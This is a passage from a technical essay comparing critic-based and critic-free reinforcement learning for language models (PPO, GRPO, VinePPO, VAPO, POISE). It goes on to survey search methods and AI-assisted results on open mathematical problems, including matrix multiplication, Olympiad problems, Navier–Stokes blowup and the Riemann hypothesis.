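The argument for critics, which learn to estimate value, is that they help with credit assignment, or working out which moves affected the result. In Jang's example, two equally strong Go programs played 30,000 moves, only one of which was worth learning from. He told Patel that copying the winner's moves can still work over millions of games if the method cancels out the effect of moves that made no difference.

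Training compares each result with the result expected from the system, and the difference is called the advantage. GRPO, which has no critic, uses the average score of a group of attempts as the expected result.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a correct answer includes 3,000 tokens on an idea that the model later abandoned, GRPO makes those tokens more likely too. If an attempt fails because of a mistake in the last line, GRPO makes all the good reasoning before it less likely.

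GRPO's average is a value estimate, but only for the point before the model starts its answer. A critic gives an estimate at every token. Suppose the critic's estimate changes only once, rising from 0.25 to 0.75 when the model finds the key step. Training can use the +0.50 change to reinforce that step alone, even in an attempt that later goes wrong.

This depends on the critic being right. A setting called λ, which also appeared in TD-Gammon's learning rule, controls how much training relies on the critic. With λ = 0, the advantage of a step is the change in the critic's estimate. With λ = 1, it is the final score minus the estimate just before the step. In a correct answer, the key step and everything before it then get 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and everything after it gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Over many attempts, these advantages average +0.50 for the key step and zero for the rest. Training with λ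 = 1 is therefore noisier, but errors in the critic's estimates don't push it in the wrong direction.

### How accurate the early critics were

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the standard training method that uses a critic. The critic is usually a second copy of the language model that outputs a number instead of a token, which roughly doubles the memory needed for training.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate such critics were. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the model complete it 256 times and counted how often the answer was right.

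The larger model's critic did poorly on the competition problems. Few of its estimates for individual steps were within 0.05 of the true value at first, though 65% were by the end of training. For most of training, it was about as likely as random guessing to pick the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings and could not evaluate the more varied steps that followed.

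These critics' estimates explained 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards, which is usually taken as a sign that a critic is well trained. But a critic can do well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two next steps in the same problem. AlphaGo's first value network had a similar fault, because it recognised games from its training instead of judging positions.

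Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with sampling in a method called VinePPO. At each step of a solution, VinePPO has the model finish the problem nine times and uses the share of correct answers as the value estimate. Go programs before AlphaGo evaluated moves in much the same way.

Nine samples give only a rough estimate of the model's chance of success. If the true chance is one half, the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9, and both are off by more than 0.05. Yet 70% to 90% of the sampled estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. This implies that at most of the steps the model was already almost certain to succeed or fail.

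VinePPO scored higher than both PPO and GRPO on the test problems. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one, but VinePPO needed far fewer rounds. It matched PPO's best score in a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds of the time with the large one.

Better value estimates therefore improved the training, but the system did not have to learn them. The compute needed for sampling limits how long the solutions can be. A solution with ten steps needs 90 extra completions, which is practical when solutions are short. With answers of 100,000 tokens, a critic that gives an estimate almost immediately would use far less compute, if it were accurate.

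### DeepSeek-R1 and the practical case against critics

The best-known model trained without a critic is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a pretrained model, gave it no worked examples of reasoning, and trained it with GRPO on 16 attempts per question. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%.

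At least for contest mathematics, this refutes the strong version of the claim, that a system without learned value estimates will fail however long it trains. But the AIME was a favourable case for training without a critic, because the pretrained model already solved some of the problems, so GRPO had correct answers to reinforce from the start.

DeepSeek's researchers said they left out the critic because it uses a lot of memory and computation, and because its task becomes harder as answers get longer. In a long answer, the model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

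They also compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, a common default, but came close to it with λ at 1. At 0.95, the weight of the final result shrinks by 5% for each token back from the end, so 100 tokens back it is only about 0.006. The training signal for most of a long answer then comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates.

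According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek also tried two methods closer to AlphaGo's but gave up on both early in R1's development.

- The first was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. The researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and they said that a model trained on such scores inevitably learns to exploit them.
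- The second was Monte Carlo tree search over tokens. The search needed a value model to guide it, and that model was hard to train. Without good guidance, the language model could not keep improving through search as AlphaGo Zero had.

An early failure at one company shows that the main difficulty in applying search to language was learning to judge unfinished work, the same problem that held back Go programs before AlphaGo. The failure is weak evidence that search cannot work for language.

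### What a well-prepared critic adds

Three months after R1, researchers at ByteDance reported in *VAPO* (2025) that a carefully trained critic could do better than GRPO. They used Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, and measured the average score on the 2024 AIME over 32 tries.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, with a critic | 5 |
| GRPO, no critic | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved form of GRPO | 50 |
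| VAPO, with a critic | 60 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO with the same λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to length | 45 |
| VAPO without imitating correct attempts | 54 |

Ordinary PPO failed because its critic started with badly wrong estimates. The model's answers shrank until it was replying without any reasoning. VAPO avoids this by training the critic for 50 steps before the language model starts to change. The critic learns from final results, with λ = 1. The language model uses a λ that depends on the length of the answer:

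λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 × length)

This gives 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer, so the final result keeps some influence over a larger part of a long answer.

The critic accounts for only part of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct attempts. Without this imitation, VAPO scored 54, a fairer comparison with DAPO's 50. On a contest of 30 questions, a four-point lead is about one more correct answer. VAPO also matched DAPO's score in 60% as many training steps, although each step takes more computation with a critic.

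### Giving the critic information that the model lacks

A critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the model will not have afterward. For example, AlphaStar's value function received data about the opponent that its policy did not receive. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) applied this idea to language models with 4 billion parameters.

Researchers compared GRPO's group average with an ordinary critic and a critic that received extra information. The tasks were Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles; CodeIO, in which the model predicts a program's output or a possible input; and Sudoku, in which the model filled in one cell per turn.

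| Task | Extra information | Ordinary critic compared with GRPO | Informed critic compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | The correct answer | Better | Better |
| CodeIO | Three other attempts and their scores | Slightly worse | Better |
| Sudoku | The solved grid | Worse | Better |

The extra information helped most in Sudoku. To judge a half-filled grid, an ordinary critic has to work out whether any solution fits it, which means solving much of the puzzle. A critic given the solved grid only has to compare the two. On many hard problems, judging partial progress may take almost as much skill as finding the answer. But nobody could give a critic the reference solution to an open problem, because nobody has one yet. The CodeIO critic is more promising for such problems because it needed only the model's other attempts and their scores.

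Venkatraman and colleagues also combined the group average with an ordinary critic:

expected score = (1 − ρ) × group average + ρ × critic's estimate

The weight on the critic's estimate, *ρ*, starts at zero and changes after each batch, based on which mixture would have best predicted the results. For example, if the group average is 0.25, the critic's estimate is 0.75 and *ρ* is 0.4, the expected score is 0.45. This mixture beat GRPO on Reasoning Gym and on theorem proving in Lean, matched it on CodeIO, and did worse on Sudoku.

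These scores are all from the training tasks, averaged over two or three runs. The methods with a critic also used more computing power than GRPO.

The critics might have done better with a λ slightly below 1. The main experiments used λ = 1, but lowering it to 0.999888 clearly improved the results on Reasoning Gym. In an answer of 8,192 tokens, the final result keeps about 40% of its weight at the first token when λ is 0.999888, and practically none when λ is 0.95. DeepSeek compared only 0.95 with 1, so it did not test the values in between, where a critic may be most useful.

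### Reading value estimates from the model itself

A language model may already contain an estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict how often a model would succeed. The probe used the model's internal activity while it read the question and reasoned, and the model's uncertainty about each token. Its predictions were often more accurate than those of a separate critic as large as the model.

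They then used the probe in training, in a method called POISE. The model makes two attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt's score with the probe's prediction from the other attempt. If the prediction came from the same attempt, it would depend on the answer being scored. In a test on mathematics, POISE scored 50.1, PPO with a full critic scored 49.3, and a version of POISE without this precaution scored 40.7.

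The main experiment covered six subjects, including mathematics, programming and science. The table gives the average over 17 tests.

| | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| Two attempts, no probe | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO, eight attempts | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE, two attempts | 58.1 | 49.9 |

The probe added about 1.6 points, judging by the version that made two attempts without it. POISE gives only one estimate per question, so its estimates don't show which steps helped. It improves training by providing a steadier expected score and letting the same number of attempts cover more questions. For example, 512 attempts can cover 64 questions with eight attempts each, or 256 questions with two each.

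Choi and colleagues proved that spreading a fixed number of attempts over more questions never makes the training signal noisier, provided the expected score is equally good. *VAPO*, however, reported a score five points higher with 16 attempts at each of 512 questions than with one attempt at each of 8,192. The subjects may explain some of the difference, because *VAPO* trained only on mathematics, and Choi and colleagues found that variety mattered more when training covered several subjects.

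### Training agents on one attempt at a time

Groups of attempts are less practical when a language model works as an agent, using tools over many turns, because some attempts take much longer than others and GRPO has to wait for the slowest in each group. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained on one attempt per task. With no group to average, they relied on a critic, and found that training was unstable unless the critic was good. They trained the critic in advance on a much larger dataset and kept part of its network fixed. *Li²SAO* (2026), a later variation on their method, also treats the critic's poor estimates at the start of training as the central problem.

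Other solutions do not use a critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared each attempt's score with the average for the whole batch, which contains many different tasks. With limits on how far the model could change at once, training remained stable for 6,000 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,450 updates of a 30-billion-parameter one. *SPO++* (2026) describes another critic-free approach, which uses evidence from the model's earlier attempts at the same task.

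None of these experiments found a type of problem that a model could learn to solve only with a critic. But they mostly measured average scores on problems that the models already solved some of the time, where value estimates should matter least. They largely didn't test problems where complete solutions are extremely rare, which is when recognising progress helped most in the earlier ten-stage example.

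### Why AlphaGo's search does not carry over directly

AlphaGo's search finds good moves by trying them repeatedly and tracking each one's visit count and average result. Jang told Patel that a language model will most likely never produce the same continuation twice. Even if every token in a 20-token sentence has a 50% chance, the model will write that exact sentence only about once in a million tries. In a search with 1,600 simulations, almost every sentence it tried would appear only once, so visit counts wouldn't show which was best.

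A search over single tokens would revisit the same options, but one token is rarely a meaningful decision. Jang thought AlphaGo's rule might then favour obvious thoughts that are correct but do not help solve the problem.

The search also needs to score unfinished work. AlphaGo can stop looking ahead after a few moves because its value network learned from millions of games with exact results. The value of a half-written argument is the chance that the model will complete it correctly, but a search would need thousands of accurate estimates that take little compute. VinePPO estimates this chance by sampling, which is fairly accurate but slow. The critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested were fast, but their estimates barely distinguished good next steps from bad ones.

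Patel saw this as the main difference from Go, where a search can improve the next move without finishing the game. Jang considered the question open and thought looking ahead might return in another form. He expected it to suit mathematics better than a business negotiation, because a mathematician can go back and see which paths looked promising.

### Using search as a teacher

Another option is to run the search on a problem that suits it and train the language model on the results. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) did this with four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified form of Othello.

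1. They trained a program similar to MuZero on each game through self-play.
2. At each position, the program ran 50 simulations. The researchers' software turned the results into a written explanation of the best move, a plausible alternative and the opponent's likely reply.
3. A fixed copy of the language model received this explanation, while the copy in training received only the position. As the second copy wrote its own answer, training moved its token probabilities towards those of the first.

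As a control, they repeated the training with explanations from a program that followed fixed rules and did not search. They then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and on 15 board games that were not in the training data.

| Model | Mathematics: before / rules / search | Games won: before / rules / search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 / 33.9 / 36.6 | 15% / 35% / 45% |
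| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 / 51.0 / 51.4 | 45% / 45% / 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 / 74.9 / 75.0 | 54% / 56% / 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 / 19.3 / 19.2 | 45% / 50% / 50% |

The first model's mathematics score rose by 12.5 points, but it also rose by 9.8 points with the teacher that did not search. Some of the improvement may have come from practice at reasoning methodically and giving answers in the required format. Search added only 2.7 points for this model and almost nothing for the others. It helped more with games, although most of the win rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each model played few games.

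This method also lacks AlphaGo Zero's loop, in which the network and the search improved each other. Here the game programs stayed fixed, and the language model's progress never improved the search.

Other projects have used search more directly. Molfetta and colleagues cite *Stream of Search* (2024), which trained language models on complete searches written out as text, and *ASTRO* (2025), which rewrote tree searches, including the backtracking, in ordinary language. *DeepSearch* (2025) used Monte Carlo tree search during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers could be checked.

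### Whether backtracking is a form of value estimation

Patel suggested to Jang that language models may already learn something like tree search when they try an approach, decide that it isn't working and go back. Jang agreed that the models do something like human reasoning without an explicit tree. A model that writes "this approach fails" is at least acting as if it had estimated a low value for that approach.

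Training on final answers can encourage this behaviour. Suppose that after a bad start a model succeeds 5% of the time if it carries on and 30% if it starts again. Successful attempts will contain more restarts than failed ones, so GRPO makes restarting more likely. But restarting at random would also throw away good starts, so to gain the full benefit the model has to learn to tell good starts from bad ones, as a value function does.

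R1-Zero's training fits this account. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and the required format, yet the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. But such words alone are unreliable evidence, because for the later R1, DeepSeek had people and another model rewrite reasoning examples in a more conversational style. Its researchers warned that R1's vivid reasoning mostly reflected these design choices.

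The probe used by Choi and colleagues is better evidence, because it shows that a model's internal activity carries information about its chance of success. But they trained the probe to predict the average result for a question, and a model could represent that a question is hard without representing that its current approach has failed.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to convert models' written reasoning about a board game into trees showing each move the models considered and each reply they expected. They checked these trees against ones that people had made, and concluded that the models' planning was short-sighted. If this holds more widely, written reasoning is a weaker substitute for AlphaGo's search than it appears.

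Researchers could use VinePPO's sampling method for a more direct test. They could stop a model just before it abandons an approach, have it continue from there several hundred times, and count the successes, then do the same at points where it decided to carry on. If the model usually gave up when its chance of success was 5% and continued when it was 60%, its written judgements would be working as value estimates, even without a trained critic. If the chances were about the same in both cases, the backtracking would be mostly a matter of style.

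## The record on open problems in mathematics and computer science

The experiments so far mostly used problems whose answers somebody already knew. Open problems test more directly whether a model can go beyond what people know. Few open problems allow a comparison of the two approaches, because laboratories seldom try both on the same problem. The closest cases are fast matrix multiplication and the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are new to the contestants but not to the people who set them.

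### Multiplying small matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The entries can be blocks of a larger matrix, so a computer can use the same scheme to multiply the blocks, saving multiplications at each level. A scheme that multiplies *v*-by-*v* grids of blocks with *r* products lets a computer multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about n^(log_v r) operations. For Strassen's scheme that is about n^2.81, compared with n^3 for the usual method.

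Strassen's scheme, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 products instead of 64. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46, but it assumes that *x* times *y* equals *y* times *x*. This is true of numbers but generally not of the blocks that make up a larger matrix, so the method can't be applied repeatedly to save more products.

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for matrix multiplication schemes into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records what remains to be calculated. In each move, the player chooses one product and subtracts its contribution from the grid. The game ends when every number is zero, and the moves then make up a correct multiplication scheme. The player loses a point for each move, so the shortest game scores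 highest.

DeepMind's program AlphaTensor learned to play this game using AlphaZero's method. A move in the 4-by-4 game sets 48 coefficients, and AlphaTensor allowed five values for each, so there were 5^48 (more than 10^33) possible moves. Its tree search considered only a sample of them.

A one-player game has no guaranteed winner, and random moves would almost never clear the grid. Fawzi and colleagues therefore created artificial examples by picking random moves and adding up their contributions, which gave a starting grid with a known solution. AlphaTensor trained on these examples and on its own games, without using any multiplication schemes that people had devised.

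AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, starts from language models instead. Gemini models read earlier programs along with their scores and propose changes. The system automatically runs and scores the new programs, then includes the best ones in later prompts. For matrix multiplication, the programs were themselves search procedures that started with random numbers and gradually adjusted them until they formed a correct scheme.

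| Scheme for 4-by-4 matrices | Products | Exponent if repeated | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | 3.00 | Any numbers |
| Strassen's, used twice | 49 | 2.81 | Any numbers |
| AlphaTensor's (2022) | 47 | 2.78 | Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve's (2025) | 48 | 2.79 | Complex numbers |

AlphaTensor got no lower than 49 multiplications for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve did better on this problem, which DeepMind had already treated as a game, without training a network to judge unfinished schemes. But the comparison is uneven, because AlphaTensor could use only whole numbers from −2 to 2 as coefficients, so it could not have found AlphaEvolve's scheme, which needs complex numbers and halves.

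Learned judgement was not essential to AlphaTensor's kind of result either. AlphaTensor set a record by multiplying 5-by-5 matrices with 96 multiplications, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced the number to 95 by rearranging AlphaTensor's scheme without a neural network.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work. AlphaEvolve suits problems like these because even a poor attempt gets a score that can help it find a better one, whereas a proof checker gives no such help when a proof fails.

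### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Improving small schemes one product at a time was unlikely to settle how fast matrix multiplication can be. By 2026, mathematicians had shown that the smallest possible exponent, written *ω*, was below 2.3712, and many expected it to be 2. To bring the exponent down to 2.26, a 4-by-4 scheme would have to use only about 23 products, less than half as many as the schemes found by AlphaTensor or AlphaEvolve.

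In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, written by its AI, that *ω* is at most 9/4. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave a simpler version that constructs the algorithm explicitly. It starts with polynomials, which are sums of powers of a variable *z* with a coefficient in front of each. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial *A* by *c* + 1 others, *P[1]* to *P[c+1]*. We first form *c* combinations:

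E[j] = P[j] − z · P[j+1]

We then multiply each by *A*, shift the results by successive powers of *z* and add them. Almost everything cancels, and what remains is

A · P[1] − z^c · A · P[c+1]

If *c* is large enough, these two products occupy separate ranges of powers of *z*. We can read off the first and then work out the others one at a time, so *c* multiplications give *c* + 1 products.

That alone saves nothing, because each combination is one coefficient longer than the polynomials it came from. The gain comes from the empty gap between the two remaining products. Pass, generalising a step in OpenAI's proof, uses the gap to hold part of one more product, so that *c* multiplications yield *c* + 2 results. Repeating the trick in many variables, and converting the outcome into a scheme for matrices, gives any exponent above

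(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, already lower than the record people had reached after decades of work. With *c* = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows.

Pass's other ingredients are old, including an interpolation technique from 1980 and Strassen's recursion. OpenAI's proof relied on a theory that Strassen published in 1988. The result is new, but its parts were already in the literature, and the first premise of Silver and Sutton's argument doesn't account for this possibility. Human text was useful here in a way that a game would not have been, because the exponent concerns matrices of all sizes at once and a proof about all sizes needs general mathematical language. AlphaTensor's game covers only one size at a time.

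On 24 November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better, so *ω* is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If some algorithm beat 9/4, it could be used to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. The paper also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each size n. OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, though only for circuits without division.

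Besides Pass's version, Amir Shpilka published an exposition of the upper bound with an explicit algorithm. Maier reports that Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam extended the bound to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). The algorithm has no practical use because it reduces the work only for enormous matrices.

### Olympiad problems

Of the systems that use AlphaZero's method, AlphaProof works on problems closest to those that language models work on. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

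1. A network trained on code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate the steps of human proofs in Lean.
2. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Because it could translate a problem in several ways, this gave about 80 million formal statements.
3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one with a tree search. Its network suggested the next step and estimated how many more steps the proof would need. Lean checked the steps, and successful proofs became new training data.
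4. For a hard contest problem, the system also generated many variants of that problem and trained on them before returning to the original.

AlphaProof could learn even from a mistranslated problem, because it was still a precise statement to prove or refute. The variants in the fourth step provided early successes, which hard theorems alone do not.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

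Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that OpenAI's model worked within the human time limit and without internet access, and that OpenAI graded its own entry. The contest's coordinators graded Google's.

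The language models scored higher, in less time and without needing the problems translated into a formal language. But the problems were different each year, and AI had improved generally in the year between the systems. The proofs also differ in reliability, because Lean checks every step of an AlphaProof solution, whereas people had to check the language models' proofs by reading them.

Both approaches to the Olympiad began with human data but differed in whether the system had explicit value estimates and a tree search, so the contest is better evidence about claims 3 and 4 than about claim 5. The 2025 results show that a system can reach gold without AlphaProof's kind of search through formal proof steps. They are weaker evidence about value estimates, because OpenAI did not disclose how it trained its model.

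Some of the same researchers have since combined the two approaches. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent in which language models propose strategies and Lean checks the steps. The agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The team included Hubert and Aja Huang, the second author of the original AlphaGo paper.

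### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents and their supervisors

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians don't know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each.

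On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the speed of a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can become unbounded in finite time. The abstract of *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts from rest and whose total energy stays limited. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run in unusual detail. A group of about 10,000 copies of an internal model, working in parallel, found the proof. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. They took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. GPT-6 Astra, a separate model, then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version.

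OpenAI's staff supplied no part of the proof, by this account, but they did steer the work.

- They chose the problem and gave its different versions to separate groups, some looking for a proof that fluids stay smooth and others for a blowup.
- A group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
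- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group for the others.
- They replaced the model with a further trained version partway through.

Some of this steering served the same purpose as value estimates in AlphaGo. OpenAI's staff moved agents to the problem that looked most promising, and Codex picked out the ideas worth sharing. Both tasks required judging unfinished mathematics, but the judgements took the form of decisions and written summaries rather than numbers attached to nodes in a search tree.

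The agents also had human work to start from. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

The scale of the run makes it hard to attribute the result to any single factor. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the decisive idea, then 10,000 independent agents would find it about 63% of the time. Real agents share their ideas, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how many attempts can make up for poor judgement about which attempt to pursue. This works only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt, which Lean provided here.

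On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Terence Tao described their work as heavily AI-assisted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Because two experts were in charge throughout, their work is a less clear test of what a model can do by itself than OpenAI's run.

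### The Riemann hypothesis

The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. This limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but it raised the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

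Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces part of that work, a three-and-a-half-hour session by one Claude agent. Another Claude had instructed the agent to develop a particular idea. The agent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. This looks like useful backtracking, but the transcript omits the model's private reasoning, so it doesn't show how the agent decided to change its approach.

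An AI-generated proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis appeared in October. This hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they can lie. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Alpöge's timeline of the full proof runs from 6 October to 16 November, and its first entry is an OpenAI result. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two methods that had worked in a simpler "toy" setting, and guided the work to the right comparable case. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

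His example concerns a method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov that proves a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. The method uses polynomials that have repeated zeros at the same point, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length would be the square root of the range of primes under study, or about 1,000 links for primes up to a million.

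The proof exists only as about 17 million lines of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Still, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted every step.

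Alpöge's share of the credit matters here because a proof that depended on expert judgement is weaker evidence of what the model could do without it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that Alpöge's guidance over several months was critical. Alpöge's own account partly supports this, since he supplied the starting combination and chose the setting. But by the same account, Claude did more than fill in details. It came up with the theta-lift idea, and no person could have supervised each step of an argument that its human author cannot yet explain.

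Tao said in March that proving the Riemann Hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof looks more like the second. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A model whose training on human text included all of that literature has an advantage over any specialist in making such connections.

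### Results with less human help

Other proofs needed less guidance. OpenAI's October collection contained 377 results by Quanta's count and 706 by Williams's. OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

A short prompt can still get a model to do a lot of work. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt OpenAI published for an earlier proof of a 50-year-old conjecture included an instruction to share the task among as many as 64 agents. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said most of that prompt was meant to get the model to put in enough effort. He also suspects that some problems keep their reputation for being hard partly because it discourages people from trying them.

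In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question cannot, on most random inputs, use exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the company's research system, which runs a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that experts had gone through the argument and understood it.

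Google DeepMind's work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture was closer to Alpöge's collaboration. The conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation into primes. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026) reports that a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

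These are the successes, and laboratories publish far less about their failures. In August OpenAI released ten proofs of results on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The number of failed attempts is also unknown for the October collection. OpenAI's September run is more informative about failures, because it began with all the open Millennium problems and produced a solution to one.

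### What the proofs say about the claims

The systems behind these proofs all began with human text, so a system can solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades without starting from scratch. Stronger evidence against claim 5 is unlikely. The proofs also count against the strong form of claim 1, that training on human examples permanently limits a model to human level. Nobody had proved that *ω* is 9/4, and most people who had an opinion expected a different answer, so the model cannot have copied the result.

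The proofs do not show what imitation can do by itself, because the leading language models also go through reinforcement learning, and a run such as OpenAI's makes an enormous number of attempts and uses Lean to verify the result. The proofs also do not settle the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes rare successes common. It would be too expensive to test whether a base model could have found the Navier–Stokes proof once in a billion runs.

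The outcome checks mattered. OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers from its October collection after someone found a sign error, and Maier notes that none of the three had a Lean version. Mathematicians may come to treat the formal proofs as settled and the rest as drafts.

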